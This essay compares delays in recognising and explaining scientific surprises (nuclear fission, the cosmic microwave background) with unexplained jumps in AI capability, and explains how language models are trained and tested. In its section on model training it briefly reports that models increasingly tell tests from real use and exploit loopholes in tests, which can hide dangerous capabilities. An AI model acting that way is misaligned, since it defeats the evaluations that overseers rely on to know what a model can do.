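# Lessons from surprise scientific discoveries for anticipating unexplained jumps in AI capability

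## Observing an effect, recognising it and explaining it

Scientists sometimes observe an effect years before anyone recognises or explains it. Physicists split uranium nuclei in the 1930s without knowing it. Astronomers recorded traces of radiation left over from the early universe more than twenty years before anyone identified it. Since 1986, physicists have worked with ceramics that lose all electrical resistance at temperatures that no agreed theory yet explains.

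In cases like these, people have to decide what to do about a real effect that nobody can explain. A laboratory has to decide whether to publish, a journal whether to print, and a government whether to fund the work, restrict it or wait. Artificial intelligence has raised the same problem in the 2020s, because developers often learn what a new system can do only by testing it after building it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the "evidence dilemma" that policymakers therefore face. If they act too early, they may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed to serious harm.

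### Four dates and the lags between them

An effect here is a repeatable observation, whether or not anyone knows its cause. Its history has four dates worth distinguishing. Observation comes when someone first records the effect, even if they mistake it for something else. Recognition comes when someone sees that existing theory does not explain it. Explanation comes when most specialists accept an account of the cause that also predicts something new. The institutional response is the first deliberate action that a laboratory, journal, government or other body takes because of the effect.

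The time from observation to recognition is the recognition lag, and the time from recognition to explanation is the explanation lag. Together they make up the whole delay:

interpretation lag = recognition lag + explanation lag

The response lag also runs from recognition, but it ends with the institutional response, which may come well before the explanation.

An invented case shows how much depends on the choice of dates. In 1950 a technician records a small dip in the electrical resistance of an alloy and blames a loose contact. In 1953 a second laboratory publishes the same dip and puts it down to impurities. In 1958 a physicist rules out contacts and impurities and points out that the accepted theory of metals leaves no room for the dip. A research ministry sets up a programme on the alloy in 1960. A theorist proposes the right account in 1964, an experiment confirms one of its new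 predictions in 1966, and by 1969 most specialists have come round. By the definitions above, the recognition lag is eight years, the explanation lag eleven and the interpretation lag nineteen. The response lag is two. Other start and end points give other answers, in years:

| Start of the count | First correct proposal (1964) | Prediction confirmed (1966) | General acceptance (1969) |
|---|---|---|---|
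| First record (1950) | 14 | 16 | 19 |
| First publication (1953) | 11 | 13 | 16 |
| Recognition (1958) | 6 | 8 | 11 |

A historian could truthfully report a lag of six years to show that science absorbs surprises quickly, or nineteen years to show the opposite. If no one had explained the effect by 1970, a historian writing that year could say only that the explanation lag was at least twelve years. Statisticians call such a case censored. Leaving censored cases out of an average makes the typical lag look shorter than it is.

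### Whether a discovery has a date

The philosopher and historian of science Thomas Kuhn thought that discoveries are hard to date because of the idea of discovery itself. Kuhn (1962), in *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, used oxygen as his example. In 1774 the English clergyman and chemist Joseph Priestley heated red oxide of mercury, collected the gas that came off and took it for nitrous oxide, which he already knew. In 1775, after more tests, he decided that it was common air with less than the usual amount of phlogiston, the substance that chemists then believed burning bodies gave off. Antoine Lavoisier, in France, also reported in 1775 that the gas was air, only purer. By 1777 he had concluded that it was a distinct gas and one of the two main constituents of the atmosphere, a conclusion Priestley never accepted.

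Nobody had discovered oxygen before 1774, and somebody had by 1777 or shortly after, but any exact date in between is arbitrary. In 1774 Priestley had an impure sample and misidentified it. If holding impure oxygen were enough, everyone who ever bottled air would have discovered it. In 1775 Priestley and Lavoisier both thought the gas was a form of air. Even in 1777 Lavoisier believed it was a "principle of acidity" combined with caloric, the supposed matter of heat. Chemists kept the principle of acidity until after 1810 and caloric until the 1860s, but oxygen had long been an ordinary substance by then, so its discovery did not depend on abandoning those ideas. Kuhn concluded that discovering something new means "recognizing both that something is and what it is". When nobody has the right concept ready, these two steps happen separately, and the second takes time.

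Part of the delay came from a standard test that worked well for every gas Priestley expected to meet. To judge the "goodness" of a gas, both chemists shook two volumes of it over water with one volume of nitric oxide and measured what remained. Common air left one volume. The new gas left nearly the same amount, so they classed it as air. Much later, and partly by accident, Priestley tried four times as much nitric oxide and found almost nothing left.

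Hudson (2001), in *Discoveries, When and By Whom?*, objected that Kuhn found no definite date only because he never said how well a discoverer must understand the discovery. For Hudson, a discoverer needs only a description good enough to identify the thing in normal circumstances and a demonstration that something fits it. Priestley could describe a highly respirable gas that supports burning and forms part of common air, and he could produce it. His false beliefs about phlogiston do not matter on this view. Discoveries then have dates and discoverers, although Hudson leaned towards crediting the discovery of oxygen to Carl Scheele, a Swedish apothecary who isolated it before Priestley but published later.

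Schindler (2015), in *Scientific Discovery*, considers that standard too low. Physicists had observed cathode rays since 1869 and could identify them by their behaviour, but this did not show that the rays consist of electrons. Schindler instead requires knowledge of enough of a thing's essential properties to distinguish it from everything else known at the time. In 1897 J. J. Thomson could meet this requirement by identifying a negatively charged particle, because physicists knew of no other negatively charged particle. The same finding would not be enough to establish a new particle today.

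Much of this dispute is about who deserves to be called the discoverer, which we don't need to settle if we date observation, recognition and explanation separately. Hudson's standard still matters to people who have to act, because someone who can reliably tell when an effect is present can publish it, guard against it or forbid it without knowing what it is. Once physicists knew that their cathode ray tubes gave off X-rays, they could shield the tubes with lead without knowing what X-rays were. Kuhn's point still applies to dating explanations, because there is no particular day on which most specialists come to accept one.

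*Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery* (Schindler, 2025) identifies 33 Nobel Prizes in Physics from 1972 to 2024 that were awarded for a new kind of thing or a new property of one. In 19 of them, the observation came before the right idea, by a median of one year and a mean of 13.1 years. A few very slow cases raise the mean, including ordinary superconductivity, which took 46 years. In the other 14, the prediction came first, and the median wait for an observation was 38 years, probably because the experiments were so hard to build.

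One year is almost certainly too low as a base rate. Schindler measured the time to the first correct idea, which in the invented case means 1964 rather than 1969. The sample also has almost no censored cases, meaning effects still without an explanation, because the Nobel Committee waits for an explanation before it gives the prize. Schindler found one exception in 53 years, the 1987 award for the superconducting ceramics.

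### Three kinds of surprise

An effect can surprise people in at least three ways, and the delay occurs at a different stage of the discovery in each. Knowing whether observation or theory came first is therefore not enough to identify which stage was delayed.

Sometimes people see an effect and misread it. Priestley misread oxygen, and the first experimenters to split uranium misread their results for years, partly because they chose chemical tests aimed at the heavy elements they expected to find. In such cases, recognition lag can account for nearly all the delay between observing an effect and explaining it. Lavoisier, who already suspected in 1772 that something was wrong with the phlogiston theory, needed only about three years from Priestley's experiment to reach a workable account. Institutions cannot respond to an effect while it is misread, because nobody knows there is anything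 to respond to.

An effect may also follow from a theory that the people with the right instruments have not read or do not take seriously. In 1967 the physicist James Bjorken predicted a regularity in how particles such as protons behave in high-energy collisions. A team at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center observed it in 1968 without having set out to test his prediction, and then asked him to help interpret it. The result became the first compelling evidence for quarks. The discovery of radiation from the early universe is a more famous example of the same pattern. In such cases the explanation lag can be close to zero, and the delay comes from two groups of specialists not talking to each other.

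In the remaining kind of surprise, people see at once that they have something new but have no theory for it. The superconducting ceramics belong here, and so mostly do the magnetic stripes that Ronald Mason and Arthur Raff mapped on the floor of the Pacific in 1958. Raff was still calling their significance a mystery in 1961. The accepted explanation came in 1963, when Vine, Matthews and Morley combined the idea that molten rock keeps forming new sea floor along the ocean ridges with the idea that the Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time. Such cases have hardly any recognition lag, and institutions know from the start that they are dealing with something unexplained. The kinds of surprise can overlap, though. Mason and Raff tried to account only for the positive bands in the pattern and ignored the negative ones, so they too misread part of what they saw.

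### How developers make a language model

The AI systems that raise these questions are mostly language models. A language model is a program that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word). It contains a neural network, in which layers of simple units pass numbers to one another through connections whose varying strengths are called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights using a very large number of examples. As Bengio and colleagues explain, nobody writes rules for grammar or chemistry into the network.

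Training has two main stages. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, sets out the first, pretraining, step by step. The developer starts with random weights and feeds in a passage of text. At each position the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, having seen only the tokens before it. The program then computes a loss, which measures how badly the model predicted the real text, and changes every weight slightly in the direction that would have made that text more probable. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. For a passage of T tokens the loss is

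loss = −(1/T) × (log₂ p₁ + log₂ p₂ + … + log₂ p_T)

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the three tokens of a very short passage had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their contributions would be 1, 2 and 3 bits, and the loss would be their average, 2 bits. A perfect predictor would score zero. Some authors report perplexity instead, which here is 2 to the power of the loss, or 4: the model was on average as unsure as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. Log-perplexity is therefore another name for the loss.

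When pretraining loss is used to measure progress, it usually means a model's loss on text that developers kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, discuss such figures for 13 OpenAI models, all scored on one fixed sample of the company's own code. Scores from different companies are harder to compare. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that they vary with the data and with how each developer splits text into tokens.

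In the second stage, developers turn this text predictor into something useful, and much of this training is now reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the ones that score well. The score may come from people's preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs or a sum is right. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that models learn at this stage to solve science problems, write code and behave as assistants. Pretraining loss does not measure any of this learning. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, had nearly the same pretraining loss, and concludes that the company's progress in between came almost entirely from the second stage and from training models to reason at length before answering.

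Loss is useful because developers can forecast it. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates pretraining loss to model size, the amount of data and computing power. In the best-known version, from 2020, test loss falls as a power law in all three, according to the podcast CoRecursive. Each tenfold increase in computing power therefore multiplies the loss by the same factor. With an exponent of 0.05, for instance, it cuts the loss by about 11%.

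The formula has no term for what a model can do at a given loss. A capability is a kind of task that a system can do at a stated level of reliability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's curve. A jump is a gain in capability well outside the earlier trend. Researchers disagree about whether some capabilities emerge abruptly as models grow.

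Developers have to test a model to find out what it can do, usually on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Bengio and colleagues warn that benchmark scores often overstate how useful a system is in practice, because real work is messier than the tests. They also report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. An AI capability can therefore have a recognition lag too, with testers relying, as Priestley did, on a procedure that worked well in earlier cases.

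A company can build an AI model without knowing how it works. Its engineers choose and understand the layout of the network, the training text, the loss and the rule for adjusting the weights. But the weights themselves result from a vast number of small corrections, each of which only makes some piece of text or some rewarded answer slightly more likely. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the company's more specialised methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from "a much simpler and less interpretable process", namely training a predictor on a very large body of data. A developer can print out every weight in a model and still not know which of them enable it to solve an equation. To explain that capability as chemists came to explain oxygen, someone would have to identify what in the weights or the training produces it, and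 use that to predict some behaviour that nobody has yet tested.

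## Nuclear fission, 1934 to 1942

From 1934 to 1938, scientists in Rome, Paris and Berlin repeatedly split uranium nuclei but believed they were making new elements. Two chemists in Berlin then reported a result that did not fit nuclear theory, and two physicists explained it in less than a month. Governments took three more years to decide how much the discovery mattered to them.

### How Fermi's group read its results

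An atomic nucleus consists of protons, which have a positive charge, and neutrons, which have none. The number of protons, called the atomic number, determines the element. Uranium has 92, and in 1934 it was the heaviest known element. Enrico Fermi, a physicist in Rome, saw that neutrons would make good probes because a nucleus does not repel them, and his group bombarded elements with them in order of increasing atomic number.

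Pearson (2015) explains in *On the belated discovery of fission* that the nuclei of many lighter elements absorbed a neutron and then underwent beta decay, in which a neutron turns into a proton and emits an electron. This raised the atomic number by one. If uranium did the same, it would become element 93, and after a second decay perhaps element 94.

Uranium did become radioactive, but Fermi found more than four half-lives where he had expected one or two. A half-life is the time in which half of a radioactive substance decays. He concentrated on a substance with a half-life of 13 minutes and showed by chemical tests that it could not be any element from 86 to 92. He saw no need to test for much lighter elements, because physicists believed that a neutron could knock nothing bigger than an alpha particle out of a nucleus. An alpha particle has two protons, so losing one would only take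 uranium from element 92 to element 90. On that reasoning, the substance had to be element 93 or something heavier.

This belief had good support. Nobody had ever seen a larger piece come out of a nucleus, and George Gamow's successful 1928 theory of alpha decay seemed to rule it out. To leave a nucleus, a piece has to pass through a barrier created by the electrical repulsion between it and the rest of the nucleus. The chance of getting through falls exponentially with a quantity that depends on the product of their two charges. That product is 2 × 90, or 180, for an alpha particle leaving uranium, and 46 × 46, or 2,116, for two equal halves. Pearson reports that, on Gamow's theory, a slow neutron was 10⁻⁴⁵³ times as likely to split uranium in half as to eject an alpha particle.

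The calculation assumed that the neutron strikes one cluster of particles and the rest of the nucleus takes no part. In 1936 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr proposed instead that an incoming neutron shares its energy with the whole nucleus. But a large fragment would still have to cross the same barrier, so Bohr's model did not lead anyone to expect fission either.

### Noddack's objection and other missed chances

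Within months, Ida Noddack, a German chemist who had helped discover rhenium, found the gap in Fermi's argument. She pointed out in 1934 that he had not ruled out the much lighter elements, and that the nucleus might have broken into several large pieces. She was right, but almost nobody followed up her suggestion. She had offered neither an experiment nor a mechanism, and most physicists did not read the chemistry journal in which she published. Emilio Segrè, who worked with Fermi, later suggested that her reputation also counted against her, because she and her husband had claimed to have found element 43 and nobody could confirm it. The radioactivity that Fermi had attributed to an element beyond uranium in fact came from element 43, now called technetium, which fission produces.

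Noddack had shown that Fermi's conclusion did not follow from his evidence, but not that existing theory was wrong, so her paper does not count as recognition in the sense used here. But anyone who took her idea seriously could have tested it easily with an ionisation chamber, a gas-filled detector for fast charged particles. The two halves of a split uranium nucleus would fly apart with great energy and produce a large electrical pulse in the chamber. Pearson judges that this experiment would have been no harder in 1935 than in 1939.

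Fermi put irradiated uranium in such a chamber, but he was looking for alpha particles. He wrapped the sample in thin aluminium foil to block the alpha particles that uranium emits naturally, and the foil also stopped the fission fragments. Other groups apparently saw the large pulses and blamed their electronics. In 1936 Fritz Strassmann, a chemist in Berlin, thought he had found barium in irradiated uranium. His senior colleague, the physicist Lise Meitner, told him to leave the matter to physicists and throw the results away.

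Theorists had also missed a clue in Werner Heisenberg's work. By 1933 he had worked out that particles are less tightly bound in very heavy nuclei than in medium-sized ones, and that heavy nuclei contain a larger share of neutrons. A heavy nucleus that split should therefore release both energy and spare neutrons. Fermi apparently never considered this, which Pearson finds even stranger than the fact that Fermi ignored Noddack.

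The surprise is harder to understand because people had been talking about atomic energy for almost forty years. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) collects many of their predictions. In 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy called the earth a storehouse of explosives that might only need a detonator. Thirty years later Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed talk of using atomic energy as "moonshine". Both sides knew roughly how much energy nuclei contain, but they disagreed about whether anyone could make the known ways of releasing it efficient enough. When experimenters fired protons at lithium, only about one in a hundred million hit a nucleus and split it, so the machine used far more energy than the reactions released. Badash and colleagues found no one in this public debate who speculated about splitting heavy elements. The reason was that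 in four decades of experiments physicists had seen nothing larger than an alpha particle leave a nucleus.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, came closest to anticipating what followed. In 1933 he thought of a chain reaction, in which a nucleus struck by one neutron releases two, which strike two more nuclei, and so on. He patented the idea and had the British Admiralty keep the patent secret, but he could not find an element that would sustain the reaction. According to his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, he wrote to the Admiralty on 21 December 1938 to withdraw the patent. The next day, a paper went to a journal with evidence that neutrons could split uranium, the element he needed.

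### From radium to barium

Fermi's group gave up its uranium work in 1935. Two other teams continued: Meitner, Strassmann and the chemist Otto Hahn in Berlin, and Irène Joliot-Curie and Pavle Savić in Paris. Better chemistry made the results more confusing. By 1937 the Berlin team had at least nine half-lives to explain. Meitner and Frisch later recalled in *Disintegration of Uranium by Neutrons* (1939) that researchers had assigned six of them to elements beyond uranium, always assuming that the products must be close to uranium in the periodic table. To fit the half-lives to these elements, the Berlin team had to suppose that several nuclei could each exist in more than one long-lived state, which was very unusual.

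By July 1938 the Paris team had found a substance with a half-life of 3.5 hours that behaved like lanthanum, element 57. It was lanthanum, but a drop of 35 places from uranium seemed impossible, so they supposed it was the chemically similar actinium, element 89. Further tests ruled out actinium. Savić later indicated that if someone had reminded him of Noddack's paper then, he would soon have found the answer.

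Meitner, who was of Jewish origin, had to flee to Sweden in 1938. In November Hahn and Strassmann found what looked like several forms of radium, element 88. To become radium, uranium would have had to lose two alpha particles at once, which physicists thought impossible, so the two chemists checked. They had too little of the substance to handle alone, so they used the standard method of adding barium, which is chemically very similar to radium and carries it out of solution, and then trying to separate the two by repeated crystallisation. In December they found that the radioactivity stayed with the barium because the radioactive substance was itself barium, element 56.

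Fermi received the Nobel Prize in Physics on 10 December, partly for demonstrating "new radioactive elements produced by neutron irradiation". Hahn and Strassmann submitted their paper on 22 December. They wrote that as chemists they had to call the substance barium, but could not yet bring themselves to accept something so contrary to all experience in nuclear physics. They added that a series of coincidences might have misled them.

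### Meitner and Frisch's explanation

Hahn had sent the results to Meitner, who discussed them over Christmas with her nephew Otto Frisch, a physicist at Bohr's institute in Copenhagen. They started from a comparison Gamow had made several years earlier, between the nucleus and a drop of liquid. Surface tension holds a drop together, but in a nucleus the repulsion between protons counteracts it, so the more protons a nucleus has, the weaker its effective surface tension. Meitner and Frisch estimated that it would vanish at an atomic number of about 100, so uranium, at 92, is only just stable.

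When such a nucleus captures a neutron, it gains several million electronvolts of energy (an electronvolt is the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt). The drop begins to wobble. If it stretches far enough, a narrow neck forms in the middle, and the repulsion between the two ends overcomes the surface tension and breaks the neck. Because the whole nucleus changes shape, no ready-made fragment has to pass through the barrier Gamow had described.

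Two independent estimates gave nearly the same energy. The first starts from the repulsion between the fragments. In millions of electronvolts (MeV), with the distance d in femtometres (millionths of a billionth of a metre), two charges Z₁ and Z₂ have an energy of

E ≈ 1.44 × Z₁ × Z₂ / d

If one fragment is barium, with 56 protons, the other has the remaining 36. If their centres are about 14.5 femtometres apart as they separate, the energy from their electrical repulsion is 1.44 × 56 × 36 / 14.5, or about 200 MeV.

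The second estimate uses measured masses. In modern figures, the binding energy is about 7.6 MeV per particle in uranium and about 8.5 MeV in nuclei half its size. The difference is 0.9 MeV for each of 236 particles, or roughly 210 MeV in all. By Einstein's formula E = mc², the fragments together must weigh about a fifth of a proton's mass less than the original nucleus. A chemical reaction releases a few electronvolts per molecule, and ordinary radioactive decay releases a few MeV.

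The explanation predicted large pulses in an ionisation chamber, and Frisch found them in Copenhagen on 13 January 1939. He and Meitner sent off their papers three days later. Bohr, who had heard the idea from Frisch just before sailing to the United States, tried to keep it quiet until they could publish. *Bringing the News of Fission to America* (Stuewer, 1985) credits him with protecting their priority, although the news escaped at Princeton. By the end of January, laboratories in New York, Washington and Baltimore had seen the pulses too. In Berkeley, Robert Oppenheimer first used the old barrier argument to "prove" that fission could not happen, but within hours of seeing the pulses himself he was talking about bombs.

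Fermi had published his uranium results in June 1934, so the recognition lag was about four and a half years. The explanation lag was 25 days if it ended when Meitner and Frisch submitted their papers, and under six weeks if it ended with the American confirmations. The interpretation lag was thus a little over four and a half years, and recognition took about 98% of it. Other dates are defensible, but most of the delay still comes from misreading the effect. The explanation lag becomes about six months if one says that the Paris team recognised the problem in mid-1938, and more than eight months if one waits for the detailed theory that Bohr and John Wheeler published in September 1939.

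The explanation came quickly because the ideas behind it already existed. Bohr and Fritz Kalckar had even studied how a nucleus might vibrate, but they pictured it as a solid bead and thought it unlikely to change shape the way a liquid drop does.

### What governments were waiting for

Scientists could understand how a uranium nucleus splits without knowing whether fission could power a bomb. A bomb required each fission to release enough neutrons to cause at least one more, even after some had escaped or been absorbed by something else. The table lists the main institutional steps, with time counted from 22 December 1938.

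| Date | Step | Months after recognition | What it waited for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January 1939 | Physicists at Columbia University agree to keep their results quiet | 1 | Confirmation of the energy released |
| Mid-March 1939 | Columbia briefs the US Navy | 3 | Evidence that fission releases neutrons |
| Late April 1939 | Britain and Germany try to secure uranium | 4 | An estimate of the neutrons per fission |
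| 21 October 1939 | A US government committee on uranium first meets | 10 | A promising reactor calculation and access to the president |
| About June 1940 | A US committee starts screening papers on fission | 18 | Journal editors' consent |
| 15 July 1941 | A British review finds that a bomb is possible | 31 | An estimate of how much uranium a bomb needs |
| December 1941 | The US government decides to expand the work | 36 | British and American feasibility reviews |

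Only the first step depended mainly on the explanation of fission and its confirmation, and news from Washington had already overtaken it. The response lag was five weeks counting that step, or about three months counting only dealings with governments. The later, larger steps mostly waited for figures on feasibility.

The US Navy offered $1,500 for research. Szilard's calculations made a reactor of uranium and graphite look promising, and he worried that Germany might buy uranium from the Belgian Congo. He drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, dated 2 August 1939, which Albert Einstein signed. Alexander Sachs, an economist with access to the White House, delivered it on 11 October, and Roosevelt set up the Advisory Committee on Uranium. At its first meeting, the Army's representative said that morale, not weapons, wins wars. The committee received $6,000 in February 1940. By Szilard's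 account, nobody in the United States did any experiments on a chain reaction in natural uranium between the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940.

This caution was defensible. Bohr had argued in February 1939 that slow neutrons split only uranium-235, which makes up 0.7% of natural uranium. In April he said that separating enough for a bomb would take the entire efforts of a country. Britain's leading scientific advisers also doubted that anyone could build one. In the spring of 1940, Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both by then in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need only a few kilograms of uranium-235, rather than the tons estimated earlier. Badash and colleagues credit their memorandum with reviving the British project and encouraging the American one.

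A British committee code-named MAUD concluded in its July 1941 report that a bomb was feasible. US officials saw a draft that summer. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official account, puts the total value of American contracts approved by November 1941 at about $300,000. In December, after receiving the British findings and a review by the National Academy of Sciences, the US government decided to enlarge the programme. The Army took it over in the summer of 1942 as the Manhattan Project, which eventually cost about $2 billion. On 2 December 1942 Fermi's team in Chicago produced the first controlled chain reaction.

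For three years, the US government spent almost nothing on an effect that physicists already understood. It made its large commitment after an estimate that a bomb could be small enough to build, but before anyone had shown that a chain reaction would work.

### The attempts at secrecy

Szilard wanted physicists to act before they had such numbers. Soon after hearing of fission, he asked Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia, to urge Fermi, who had also moved to New York, to support secrecy. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Rabi and Szilard asked him to explain, he put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10%, which he called remote. Rabi said that 10% is not remote if it might kill you. Szilard recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing the possibility down, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

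On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote a tentative letter to Frédéric Joliot, Irène Joliot-Curie's husband, whose group in Paris was also likely to look for neutrons from fission. Szilard said that a chain reaction might lead to extremely dangerous bombs, that American physicists were discussing whether to hold back publication, and that he would cable if they decided anything. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, but didn't mention secrecy. Weart (1976) suggests in *Scientists with a secret* that the French therefore thought Szilard was acting on his own. No cable came for weeks, and in March the French group published evidence that fission releases neutrons.

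Fermi's and Szilard's teams had found the same thing at Columbia. They sent their papers to *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into Czechoslovakia, and then asked the editor to delay printing them. Fermi opposed the delay but accepted the majority's wish. On 31 March the Austrian physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled a proposal to Paris. Authors would submit papers as usual, to establish who had made a discovery first, but journals would not print them until it was clear that they would do no harm. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists agreed to help and expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate.

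The French called the proposal very reasonable but too late, because the news agency Science Service had reported in February that a group in Washington had seen neutrons from uranium. Szilard answered that these were different neutrons, which the fragments gave off some seconds later, and that the finding was harmless. Joliot replied that he favoured publishing. At Columbia, George Pegram, the dean who had to decide for the university, also gave up on secrecy. Szilard recalled that a second misunderstanding had influenced Pegram. Rabi had assumed that the Columbia results had leaked because a physicist in Illinois knew them, but Szilard had told that physicist in confidence.

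Better communication might not have saved the pact. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle and needed discoveries to attract money for nuclear power. He did not believe that everyone else would keep quiet. Later in April he wrote to Szilard that he agreed with the idea of an understanding, but it would work only if it covered every laboratory able to study the question. Bohr and Fermi also doubted that physicists could keep something so widely discussed from the Germans.

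On 22 April Joliot's group published an estimate of 3.5 neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Within days scientists had alerted the British and German governments. On 26 April a British minister asked colleagues to obtain whatever uranium they could from Belgium, and on 29 April a conference called by the German education ministry resolved to secure all the uranium in Germany. Weart regards the failure of the pact as a disaster. Secrecy would certainly have gained time, though nobody can say how much, because German physicists knew about fission and could have measured the number of neutrons themselves.

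Self-censorship worked better in 1940. Gregory Breit, a physicist in Wisconsin, persuaded American journal editors to send potentially sensitive papers on fission to a committee of scientists, who advised on whether to print them. The Smyth Report dates his proposal to April, while Weart writes that he found this solution around the beginning of June. Physicists had new reasons to accept the scheme. France was falling to Germany, and on 15 June *Physical Review* printed a paper from Berkeley on the first step towards making plutonium, which drew protests from as far away as Britain. The scheme was voluntary, but it went through the editors, so it did not require a separate promise from every laboratory. Breit also intended to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates.

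By then newspapers all over the world had reported fission and the possibility of a bomb, but scientists could still withhold the details needed to build one. In the spring of 1940 Fermi found that graphite absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. He thought it absurd to keep the measurement secret, but Pegram asked him to. Scientists in Germany later got the same measurement wrong, gave up on graphite and tried to use heavy water, of which they never had enough. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's result might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

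### Whether the delay was lucky

Segrè and Edoardo Amaldi, who had both worked with Fermi in Rome, each later suggested that someone could have discovered fission as early as 1935. The first nuclear explosion came in July 1945, about six years and seven months after Hahn and Strassmann submitted their paper. The delay in discovering fission may have been fortunate, because the same interval from the start of 1935 would have ended in August 1941, when Germany controlled most of Europe.

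But the interval would probably have been different. The war created the fear and the money that produced the bomb. According to Badash and colleagues, neither the US Army nor the US Navy spent more than seven million dollars a year on research between 1935 and 1939. A peacetime government told in 1935 that a bomb might be possible could have ignored the matter for years, or a rival could have started first. Pearson points out that earlier knowledge might have brought nuclear weapons into the war sooner, or prevented the war through fear and left the Nazis in power. It might also have started the war earlier, with each side trying to destroy the other's nuclear plants. We don't know which of these is most likely, so we can't say whether the delay did good or harm.

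We can be more confident that the delay could have been shorter. In 1934 the equipment existed and the suggestion of fission was in print, but a sheet of foil helped to hide the evidence. Because the delay depended so much on chance, its length of four and a half years is a poor guide to how long people will misread some other effect.

The case also does not show that ignorance is a good substitute for restraint. The misreading held back every country at once without any agreement, which Szilard could not achieve deliberately in 1939. But it ended only about eight months before the war began. If physicists had recognised fission in 1935, they would have had four years of peace to negotiate over it, though they might well have spent those years as they spent most of 1939, assuming that a bomb was a problem for the next generation.

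## The cosmic microwave background, 1941 to 1965

The physicists who missed fission had the evidence in their own laboratories and misread it. A measurement of the cosmic microwave background had existed since 1941 and a theory since 1948, but most of the people involved did not know of each other's work. Physicists connected theory and measurement in 1965, after two radio astronomers had spent most of a year trying to explain noise in their antenna.

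### Why a hot early universe leaves radiation behind

The cosmic microwave background is faint radiation that reaches the Earth almost equally from every direction. It has the spectrum of a black body, an object that absorbs all the light falling on it and emits radiation with a spectrum that depends only on its temperature. The background's temperature is about 2.7 kelvin (K), or 2.7 degrees Celsius above absolute zero.

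Such radiation should exist if the universe is expanding and was once very hot. *Alternative Explanations of the Cosmic Microwave Background* (Ćirković and Perović, 2017) explains why. The early universe was a plasma of nuclei and free electrons, and the electrons scattered light so often that it could not travel far. Matter and radiation therefore settled at the same temperature. As space expanded, it stretched the radiation's wavelengths, which cooled the radiation but preserved its black-body spectrum. After about 400,000 years the plasma had cooled to roughly 3,000 K, and electrons and nuclei combined into atoms, which hardly scatter light at all. Space has since expanded by a factor of about 1,100, so the radiation should now be at 3,000 / 1,100, or about 2.7 K.

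The first people to estimate this temperature took another route. George Gamow, whose theory of alpha decay had misled physicists about fission, was working in the United States by the 1940s and thought that the chemical elements had formed in the first minutes of the universe. The first step is to make deuterium, a nucleus of one proton and one neutron. Above about a billion kelvin, radiation breaks deuterium up as fast as it forms, so the process must have begun at around that temperature. Gamow's colleagues Ralph Alpher and Robert Herman estimated how dense matter must have been at that moment to produce the elements we see. Density falls with the cube of the expansion and temperature falls in proportion to it, so

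T now = T then × (density now / density then)^(1/3)

Peebles (2013), in *Discovery of the Hot Big Bang*, reconstructed Alpher and Herman's calculation. With an early density of 4.8 × 10⁻⁶ grams per cubic centimetre and a present density of 10⁻³⁰, the formula gives 5.9 K. Alpher and Herman published a figure of "about 5" in 1948. They needed some luck to get so close. Peebles points out that the early density printed in the same paper would have given 19 K, that nobody knew the present density well, and that they had overlooked how hard it is to build elements heavier than helium. The group's later estimates went as high as 50 K.

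### Seven years before the prediction, and sixteen after

Andrew McKellar, a Canadian astronomer, had by then already taken the temperature of the radiation without knowing it. He used cyanogen, a molecule of one carbon and one nitrogen atom, which drifts in the gas between the stars. Cyanogen absorbs starlight at slightly different wavelengths depending on whether it is rotating, so the strengths of the dark lines in a star's spectrum show how many molecules are in each state. For the two lowest states the ratio is

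rotating / not rotating = 3 × e^(−5.45/T)

where T is the temperature in kelvin, 5.45 is the energy gap between the states expressed in the same unit, and the 3 is there because the rotating state comes in three versions. McKellar's answer of 2.3 K corresponds to about 28 rotating molecules for every 100 at rest. What sets them rotating is background radiation with a wavelength of 2.64 millimetres.

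McKellar doubted that a temperature meant much in such thin gas. Walter Adams, who had taken the spectra, thought he could already explain the temperature. According to *The Discovery of the CMB*, a history from the Jodrell Bank observatory, Adams noticed that 2.3 K agreed well with a "temperature of space" that Arthur Eddington had calculated from the total energy of starlight. But hardly any of that energy is at millimetre wavelengths, where starlight alone would have given a temperature of about a hundred-millionth of a kelvin.

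Several radio measurements then came out a few degrees too warm:

| Year | Who | Wavelength | Result | What they made of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | McKellar | 2.64 mm | 2.3 K | A temperature of doubtful meaning |
| 1948 | Alpher and Herman | (prediction) | about 5 K | No proposal for a search |
| 1955 | Le Roux, France | 33 cm | 3 ± 2 K | Even emission from the whole sky |
| 1957 | Shmaonov, USSR | 3.2 cm | 4 ± 3 K | No explanation |
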